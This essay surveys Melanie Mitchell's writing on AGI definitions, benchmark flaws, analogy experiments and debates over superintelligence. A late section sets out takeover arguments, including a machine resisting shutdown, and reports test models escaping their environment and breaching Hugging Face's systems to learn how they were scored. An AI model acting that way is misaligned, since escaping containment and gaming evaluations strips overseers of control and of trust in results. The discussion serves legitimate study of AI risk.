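# Melanie Mitchell's essays on artificial general intelligence and claims about AI

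## Who Mitchell is, where she writes and how she judges a claim

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for research on complex systems. She studies how people and machines form abstractions and draw analogies. She also writes for general readers about what the makers of artificial intelligence claim for it and whether their tests support those claims. The largest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, though the term has no agreed definition. She mostly criticises the field's methods. She thinks it has built impressive systems but runs poor experiments on them.

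Mitchell came to AI through *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's study of logic, paradox and thought, which she read at college. She then pursued Hofstadter as a doctoral adviser, as she recounted in Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Together they built Copycat, a computer model of analogy-making, and published papers on it from 1988. Mitchell received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990, a bad year for the field, and people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Her later research covered genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to a problem by selection, and complex systems more widely. The biography on her website also lists posts at Los Alamos National Laboratory and Portland State University, and six books, including *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for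 Thinking Humans* (2019).

According to Mitchell's list of *Essays and Book Reviews*, the essays relevant here begin in December 2021, when Quanta published *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* Quanta published *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* a year later. Science then ran seven of her columns. The two from 2023 covered how to tell how smart AI systems are (July) and whether they understand the world (November). The three from 2024 covered AGI (March), the Turing test (August) and the metaphors people use for AI (November). The two from 2025 covered machine reasoning (March) and chatbots that lie (July).

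In her newsletter, named after her 2019 book, Mitchell responds to AI developments more quickly than she could in a book. In December 2024 she asked whether OpenAI had just solved abstract reasoning. In September 2025 she answered Thomas Friedman's New York Times columns on AI in a post titled "Magical Thinking on AI", and she later wrote up her keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The Yale Review published her longest recent essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, on 8 June 2026.

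Mitchell had already set out much of the thinking behind these pieces in a 2021 paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She blamed four fallacies for the field's decades of swings between confident forecasts and collapses in funding. Researchers mistake success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. They assume that machines will struggle with what people find hard, such as chess, and easily do what people find easy, such as walking down a crowded pavement, when the reverse is nearer the truth. They give programs and tests names like "learning" and "reading comprehension", and then assume the names are accurate. They also assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain and doesn't depend on a body, emotions or a social life.

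Mitchell's point about names still holds, and most of her later criticism of testing builds on it. Her point about first steps looks weaker now, because one of her examples was GPT-3, OpenAI's language generator, which somebody had called a "step toward general intelligence", and the far broader systems of 2026 descend from it.

### Why a high score can mislead

Most of the claims she examines concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple numerical units, and it learns by predicting the next word in a text. Given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The probability should be high for "deserved" and low for "grapes". A separate training program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections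 (GPT-3 had about 175 billion) to make the word that actually came next more probable. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of the model's answers, enables the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for scoring such a system. GSM8K, for example, contains more than eight thousand primary-school arithmetic word problems. Companies report benchmark scores when they announce new models, and conferences accept papers because a score went up.

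Mitchell made most of her case against reading much into AI systems' test scores in her first Science column, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023). She begins with data contamination, the possibility that a model's training text included the test items or close copies of them. OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did much better on coding problems published before 2021 than on later ones. OpenAI had searched the training data for the test questions, but only for exact matches. In the newsletter version of her NeurIPS lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell adds a subtler form of contamination that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Even if the question wasn't in its training data, a model may piece together the answer from similar questions without having the general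 skill.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. One network classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Another did well on a reasoning test in which answers containing the word "not" happened to be correct more often. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal such shortcuts, or show whether the model would give the same answer twice or cope with a rewording that no person would notice. Many of the tests were also written for people. Bar exams were designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet, so a pass is weaker evidence of competence in a machine than in a law graduate.

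The evidence for the contamination and shortcut cases is solid, because in each one somebody looked for the flaw and found it. Mitchell's own demonstrations in her 2023 column are weaker. She reworded one exam question that ChatGPT had answered well, and its new answer was nonsense. She also varied one physical-reasoning test, and GPT-4 failed it. These are single prompts, and in the same column she quotes with approval a warning against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. Her broader claim, that scores rarely predict how a system does in real use, also rests on examples rather than a measured correlation.

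### Clever Hans and the six principles

Mitchell takes her remedy from psychology. People often call LLMs "alien intelligences", and she replies, following the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, that scientists already have a century of practice studying babies and animals, which can't be relied on to describe their own minds. She drew six principles from that practice and presented them in the lecture, and then in a 2026 article for AI Magazine.

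Mitchell returns most often to the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to add, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected a hoax by the trainer, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

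The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then asked what else could produce the same taps. If Hans really calculated, he should succeed even when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst tested both conditions, and Hans failed in each. Hans had been watching for a slight, involuntary change of expression as the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could not suppress it even when he tried. The ordinary demonstrations could never have revealed this, however many right answers Hans gave, because the questioner always knew the answer and stood in view.

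The story illustrates her second principle, that researchers should distrust their own hypotheses as well as other people's and design control experiments to test rival explanations. Her parallel example from AI, which she told Quanta she believed was real, is a system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. The control experiment removed the diagrams, and the system still answered correctly by using associations in the wording of the questions.

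Mitchell uses a second example to argue that one round of controls seldom settles a question. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a different group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top, and only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly. The 2007 study's first author countered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks AI needs long disputes like this and hardly has any, because its conferences look down on replication as "incremental".

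The first principle is to watch for one's own habit of seeing human traits in nonhumans. For example, a monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified. The third is to vary the test items in ways that should not matter and check whether the score stays the same. The fourth is to be curious about how a system got its answer. Mitchell's group, for example, has asked models to state the rule behind their solutions to visual puzzles.

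The fifth separates performance from competence, because a careless test can underrate a machine as easily as overrate it. Jean Piaget concluded that young infants do not know a hidden toy still exists, because they do not look for it. Later psychologists argued that the infants do know but cannot yet coordinate the search. Similarly, Hu and Frank showed in 2024 that some small language models did badly when asked outright whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

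The sixth principle is to study errors and publish negative results. When Mitchell was a graduate student, she and a colleague set out to confirm a hypothesis their adviser had published about genetic algorithms. It did not hold up, and finding out why led to a series of papers.

### The kiwi problem

Her best-known example of the third principle comes from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. For a harsher test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, subtracted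 the five smaller ones and answered 185.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Names and numbers changed | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing names and numbers had little effect on the stronger models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that even the drops they found there would not be significant under a statistical test that other researchers prefer. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error. They took it as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason, but the result does not show that much. They gave the altered problems only to models, so the study cannot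 tell how many schoolchildren would also have subtracted the five small kiwis because they assumed that every detail in a maths problem was relevant.

Later work on models' internals also complicates the pattern-matching explanation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote their own irrelevant clauses because Apple never released its set. They traced the computation through the layers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The model first strips away the story, then selects the operations, then fills in the numbers, then calculates. The irrelevant clause disrupts the second step through a small set of the model's components. Strengthening the components that resist the wrong plan fixed about half of the failures without retraining. The model therefore has an orderly procedure with one weak step, which is hard to reconcile with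 mere imitation of remembered solutions.

*Jagged Intelligence* uses the kiwi problem as evidence about "today's AI systems". Its title is a recent term for the unevenness of AI abilities, in which systems excel at some problems but fail surprisingly on others that look much the same to a person. But every model in the Apple study dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on comparable variations. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. GPT-5 lost 1.3 points when names and numbers changed, and 3.8 on a set that mixes irrelevant sentences with several other alterations. Neither drop resembles a collapse, though the two studies used different questions, so these figures can't be compared directly with Apple's.

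Some brittleness remains. GPT-5 lost 7.6 to 9.1 points when Singh and colleagues rewrote the whole scenario on top of the earlier changes. Part of that drop is probably due to selection, because they screened the rewrites with three older models and threw out many of those on which all three agreed. Bad questions may also have contributed. In one of their examples of a harder rewrite, a shopper "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change, but the intended answer requires that she started with $1,100, not that she spent it.

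### "AI skeptics", and a surprise

Mitchell complains that people who publish negative results get called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and are told that their findings are not worth publishing because AI improves so fast. The kiwi problem shows that this reply is only partly right. The Apple result was true of the models it tested, and it led other researchers to look for the source of the failure, as a negative result should. But it was out of date within about two years, so anyone who cites it in 2026, including Mitchell, should also report a new test on current models.

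In the July 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell what had surprised her most. She named how far AI had got just by training on huge amounts of human language and images, and said, "I never would've dreamed it." Five years earlier, on the same programme, she had said that such machines could not transfer their skill from one domain to another. She gave the example of a system that mastered an Atari game but had to start again when somebody moved the paddle by a few pixels. Asked in 2026 whether this still held, she said that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer for a model "trained on everything".

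That is candid, but it makes her third principle hard to apply. A test of generalisation needs items unlike the training data, and because the companies do not publish that data, a critic can attribute almost any success to something in it. Unsolved problems best avoid this difficulty, since no training set contains their answers. The interviewer raised one that an AI had recently settled, a question of Paul Erdős's about distances between points. The AI had connected two distant parts of mathematics, a step Mitchell called creative. She then wanted to know how many wrong approaches the model had tried first, and how it had recognised the right one.

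## Arguments about what AGI, superintelligence and intelligence mean

People use the term "AGI" for very different things, so the claim "this system is an AGI" is too unclear to test, unlike "this system solves primary-school word problems." In her Science column *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) also objects that many people who build AI have an idea of intelligence that people who study humans and animals would reject.

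### How the term changed

Early AI researchers wanted a machine with the whole range of human abilities. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as expecting such a machine within three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Over the following decades, researchers built narrow systems instead, such as programs that played chess or transcribed speech.

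In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell explains that the term AGI became popular in the early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed too far. According to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book in 2001, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested adding the word "general". Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

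Developers have since narrowed the goal to "cognitive tasks", Mitchell writes, because they found that beating people at chess was much easier than folding laundry or fixing plumbing. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Mitchell takes the word "most" to exclude work like plumbing. Press reports in December 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

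Some researchers have tried to be more exact. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many different environments, especially simple ones. K depends on which computer runs the programs, which makes the formula less objective than it looks. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a suitable choice of computer makes any software agent score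 as optimal. The survey also covers two rival definitions, by François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to generalise and acquire new skills, and Pei Wang, who defines it as adaptation with limited resources. By either definition, a chess program that never learns anything new has little intelligence, however well it plays.

### Her objection and two replies

Mitchell objects to treating intelligence as either a list of tasks or one agent's power to maximise reward. Most cognitive scientists, she writes, would deny that intelligence is a quantity that can be measured on a single scale and increased at will. They see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, most of them suited to the niche in which a species evolved. She repeats her 2021 point that intelligence depends on a body, emotions and a social life, and adds that the ability to understand other people and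 learn from them probably matters more to success than any individual's "optimization power". She concludes that forecasts about AGI rest mostly on intuition, which has a poor record in this field. Scholars once wrongly thought that a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation.

These premises describe how human intelligence works. They apply to machines only if any general intelligence must work in a similar way, which Mitchell doesn't show. She reports that many specialists doubt whether anyone can separate the "cognitive" part of intelligence and capture it in a machine without a body.

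Two days after the column appeared, Bowen Xu, then a doctoral student working on AGI at Temple University, addressed this gap in *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"* (2024). Xu agrees that the field lacks a rigorous definition but denies that the term is empty. He takes "general" to mean general-purpose rather than built for one domain. He argues that a system may need a body and local knowledge to handle a particular domain and still have a general way of learning that works in unfamiliar ones. In his account, researchers form the concept of intelligence by abstracting from people, animals, groups and perhaps aliens, so they leave out biological detail on purpose. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence has to be humanlike, but Xu overstates Mitchell's position when he says she denies that machines can have intelligence at all.

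Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, gave a bolder reply in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from the informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to the summary in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that fairness requires judging machines by the standard we apply to people. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and on much weaker evidence than current LLMs provide. By that standard, they say, AGI has arrived.

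They consider the demand for a body a prejudice that people apply only to AI. They argue that anyone would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had a body and grew up using it, so his example doesn't answer Mitchell's point about where human abilities come from. It shows that a person can remain brilliant after losing movement. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that because the four define AGI by what humans can do, they can hardly call it biased to count the human tasks that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

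In the same comment thread, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Good answers are therefore evidence of intelligence only when combined with knowledge of how the answerer produces them, as the case of Clever Hans also showed. But a table filled in by people can't contain the solution to a problem no person has solved, so the comparison doesn't fit AI systems that prove new theorems.

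### "AGI has arrived"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

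Neither Brockman nor Huang said what he meant by AGI. The Next Web credits Brockman with the definition in OpenAI's charter, but in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he calls AGI "this blurry thing" and says people have their own definitions. He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". At the briefing he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that the technology columnist Siegler quotes. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. He left that definition out of his September post, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

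The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing standard. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Astra had strong results on some of them. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. It also reported 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had run Astra on several of the others, and the society found that no test is generally accepted. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but by the company's account a more capable internal model had produced the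 proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

Other definitions are stricter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage list ten tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of AGI. One task is to write a screenplay that could win an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adult could do, so Chen and colleagues' complaint about double standards is fair on this item. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses a looser definition. He told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. By his account, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but not very good. For that reason, he and Peter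 Norvig had announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

| Who set the standard | What counts as AGI | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Doing an open-ended range of things without specific training | Qualifies, as did the chatbots of 2023 |
| Hassabis | Nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Unproven: published tests cover part of the range |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Unproven, for the same reason |
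| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Falls short, in the economist Basil Halperin's judgement |
| Huang in March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | No such company yet |

Halperin suggests looking for consequences instead. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth to 10% a year, inflation-adjusted interest rates would also move towards 10%. They have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but the release of Astra added little. This test measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

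Mitchell's argument about the word "AGI" has held up very well. The same model passes or fails depending on which definition in the table is used, so "AGI has arrived" means almost nothing until the speaker picks one. Her argument about the nature of intelligence has fared worse. Read as a forecast, it implied that systems without bodies would stall well short of research mathematics, and they did not. Her point about society may help explain why, since LLMs learn from an enormous record of what people have said to one another and so, in a sense, also get their competence from a culture.

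### Could a superintelligence be so foolish?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The standard argument that it would be dangerous starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system's capability and its goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to reach it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. People can't write down everything they care about, so the goal they give it will leave something out. A system far more capable than they are would then take what it needed and prevent them from interfering, without any malice.

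In Bostrom's example, people tell a superintelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. It gains control of the Earth's resources and turns everything into paper clips, because nobody told it to preserve the planet. In a version by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, people ask an AI to fix the climate, and it releases a virus because humans are the main obstacle.

Mitchell thinks this machine makes no sense, because it is supposed to be clever enough to outwit all of humanity yet lack the common sense to see what people meant. In *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'*, a 2019 New York Times essay, she answered the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* contains a similar climate story. She argued that general intelligence as we know it can't be separated from common sense and values. In a December 2022 Quanta essay on aligning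 AI with human values, she discussed Russell's proposal that machines should infer what people want by watching what they do. She doubted that this would capture an idea like kindness, which depends so much on the situation, and she wanted a better scientific account of intelligence before anyone assumed that goals could be added separately. In her 2024 column, she added that people become better at foreseeing the effects of their actions, and at changing course, as they become more intelligent.

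Part of this dispute is about the definition of "intelligence". In Legg and Hutter's formula the reward can be anything, so anyone who accepts their definition also accepts the orthogonality thesis. Mitchell rejects the definition. But if a system is extremely good at reaching goals, its goals affect how dangerous it is, whether or not we call it intelligent.

Russell replies that understanding people is different from caring about what they want. A machine may know that people object to its plan, but the objection gives it a reason to stop only if its objective includes their wishes. Otherwise the objection is an obstacle, and a machine that understands people well will be better at getting around it. Even a robot that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

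Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how AI might resemble the brain, answers Mitchell with an argument about the human brain in his essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his account, most of the brain learns from scratch, while older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives, including those behind compassion, so engineers could copy the learning part and give it quite different drives. Some people come close to this, since a high-functioning sociopath can understand others very well without caring about them. Byrnes's theory of the brain is contestable, but the example doesn't depend on it, and it shows that insight into other people doesn't guarantee goodwill, even in a species that evolved to live in groups.

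Mitchell's remaining doubt is about the single fixed goal. She quotes Katja Grace's remark that taking over the universe would be a laughable step toward almost any human goal. Xu defends AGI but agrees with Mitchell here. He thinks a real AGI would learn many goals from experience, often conflicting ones, and have limited means of pursuing them, so the paperclip story wouldn't apply to it. That is a reasonable description of what he hopes to build, but other people may build something different.

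Today's systems partly support both Mitchell and Russell. They rarely take instructions as literally as the paperclip machine does, because they have learned much about what people usually mean, so Mitchell was right to find that literalness odd. But they sometimes do things their makers clearly don't want. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their closed environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the models seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. The models were nowhere near superintelligent, and nothing shows that they had a lasting goal, but the incident is a small real example of the gap Russell describes between what a system knows and what it does.

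Mitchell also doubted that an AI could quickly make itself superintelligent by rewriting its own software, because we can't re-engineer our own brains at will. This comparison now looks weak, because an AI that can help build its successor doesn't have to rewrite itself. Axios reported that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and Brockman told Stratechery that the company had used its own model to help design a chip. We need to measure how much such help speeds up progress, because we can't infer it from an analogy with brains.

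At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined her in opposing the motion, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Before the debate 67% of the audience supported the motion, and afterwards 64% did. The opponents won under the rules because they had moved more votes, although the swing was only three points and most of the audience still disagreed with them.

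### A mind or a library?

Stories about superintelligence portray AI as an individual with its own aims. Mitchell discussed such portrayals in her November 2024 Science column and developed the theme in *If it quacks like a duck*, her 2025 TLS review of a book by the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has championed the alternative view that an LLM is a "cultural technology" which, like libraries and the internet, gives people access to what others have written.

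In *These Strange New Minds*, Summerfield admits that "thinking" and "understanding" have no agreed definitions, but he sees no reason to withhold the words from LLMs. People learn what a spider is by seeing one and by hearing the word used near "web". A chatbot trained only on text can learn only in the second way, so he thinks its thinking is very different from ours, but still thinking. He also proposes a "Duck Test", by which we should assume that something that swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck, rather than invent abstruse explanations.

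Mitchell replies to Summerfield that fluent language is what fools people. In the 1960s, the chatbot Eliza imitated a psychotherapist with templates such as "Tell me more about X", and many users believed it understood them deeply. She adds that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any living person. She also accuses Summerfield of conflating whether any machine could have a mind with whether today's LLMs do. One can believe that some machine could have a mind and still deny that today's LLMs do, because they arguably lack a sense of self, motivations, feelings and any memory of their own experience.

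The Duck Test is a poor rule, because Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's cues, passed it for years. But comparing an LLM to a library also assumes its conclusion, since an LLM, unlike a library, can sometimes answer a question that none of its source texts answers.

Whether an LLM is pictured as a mind or a library has consequences for the law. Mitchell gives the example of copyright, which a mind doesn't infringe by reading a book and thinking about it, but a library does by hosting illegal copies. A month after her review, a US judge used something like both pictures in one ruling. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training an LLM on books was fair use and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The outcome depended on what the company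 had done with the books, so he didn't have to decide whether its model had a mind.

The choice of comparison also affects how AI should be regulated. If an AI is like a library or a printing press, the natural rules concern the people who stock it, publish with it and profit from it. If it is more like an agent, rules also have to cover what it may do unsupervised and who can stop it. The library comparison suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits Astra, which can fill out a draft tax return and book a tennis court. Agents can also write notes to themselves and use them later, which weakens Mitchell's point about memory. These abilities don't make agents minds, but they do mean that legislators need rules for software that acts, whatever they believe about its inner life.

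Companies also have a stake in how AI is described. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI thinks carefully about whether to talk about its models as people or as tools. Mitchell no longer relies on the library metaphor alone. In 2026, Quanta Magazine summarised her position as being that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. That is closer to Summerfield's idea of "strange new minds" than her review of his book was. It also shifts the debate from what to call AI to how it works and where it fails, which experiments can investigate.

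## Experiments on reasoning, analogy and emergent abilities

In her own experiments on language models, Mitchell applies her third principle by varying puzzles in ways that should not matter. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues named such puzzles "counterfactual tasks" in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their tasks was arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 = 13. GPT-4 and other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that they have some general skill but also rely a good deal on familiarity.

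### Puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu began the dispute about analogy with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2023. GPT-3 beat the average person or came close on four kinds of analogy test. The psychologists concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to.

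One of their tests used letter puzzles that Hofstadter had invented, the kind he and Mitchell had built Copycat to solve. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one.

The same idea works in a shuffled alphabet, where one stretch runs b f z t n and another runs p d i c s. If b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s, because n comes after t and s comes after c in this alphabet. A model is unlikely to have seen the letters in that order during training.

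In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. They gave the same puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people recruited online, who each solved 14. Some puzzles added complications, such as a target string in reverse order or one with stray letters between its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

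| Solver | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 27 | 22 | 20 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. The evidence that people are more robust than the models comes mainly from these puzzles, because people did badly on the harder ones even with the ordinary alphabet, and their scores also fell sharply when puzzles combined symbols with a single complication.

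Lewis and Mitchell also altered two of the other tests. In one, the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 scored 81% on the original grids and people scored 72%. When the empty cell could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had almost no effect on GPT-4 or people, so unfamiliar symbols don't always lower a model's score. In the other test, the solver chooses which of two stories is analogous to a third. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% either way.

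### Was counting the obstacle?

Damian Hodel and Jevin West had already reported a similar failure with a shuffled alphabet in their *Response* (2023). Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to them and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the shuffled puzzles require a solver to convert letters into positions in a list, and that language models are bad at counting. In their view, failing the puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model can't reason by analogy.

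To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to number the letters, so that b f z t became consecutive positions in the list and the change to b f z n moved the last letter by one position. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. It did equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result. Of its errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

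Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver needs to know which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. Their control experiment supports this, since GPT-4 was always right when they asked it directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet, without any code. It therefore had the information it needed for the simplest puzzles but still often failed them.

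The experiment with code also changed two things. Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, but left the version with code free to write out its reasoning, which it usually did. Their overall comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from counting and how much from working step by step. The results on ten puzzles where the solver had to continue a sequence by skipping a letter do favour counting, because GPT-4 solved only one of them, and that was the only one where it used code to measure the gap.

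Lewis and Mitchell therefore showed that these models were brittle when they had to answer at once, but not that they were incapable of the analogy. Webb's team gave good evidence that GPT-4 could find it with help. Neither team tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Newer systems show similar brittleness. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares models' answers to riddles with their answers to altered versions that contain no trick. GPT-5.4 scored 91% on the riddles and 44% on the altered versions, where it still looked for a clever solution about two-thirds of the time. The older GPT-4.1 scored about the same on both, so newer training had not helped with this problem.

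### ARC and the o3 result

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a harder test of a similar skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. Chollet meant the puzzles to need only basic notions that people share, such as objects, small numbers, symmetry and containment. He kept 200 of his 1,000 puzzles private.

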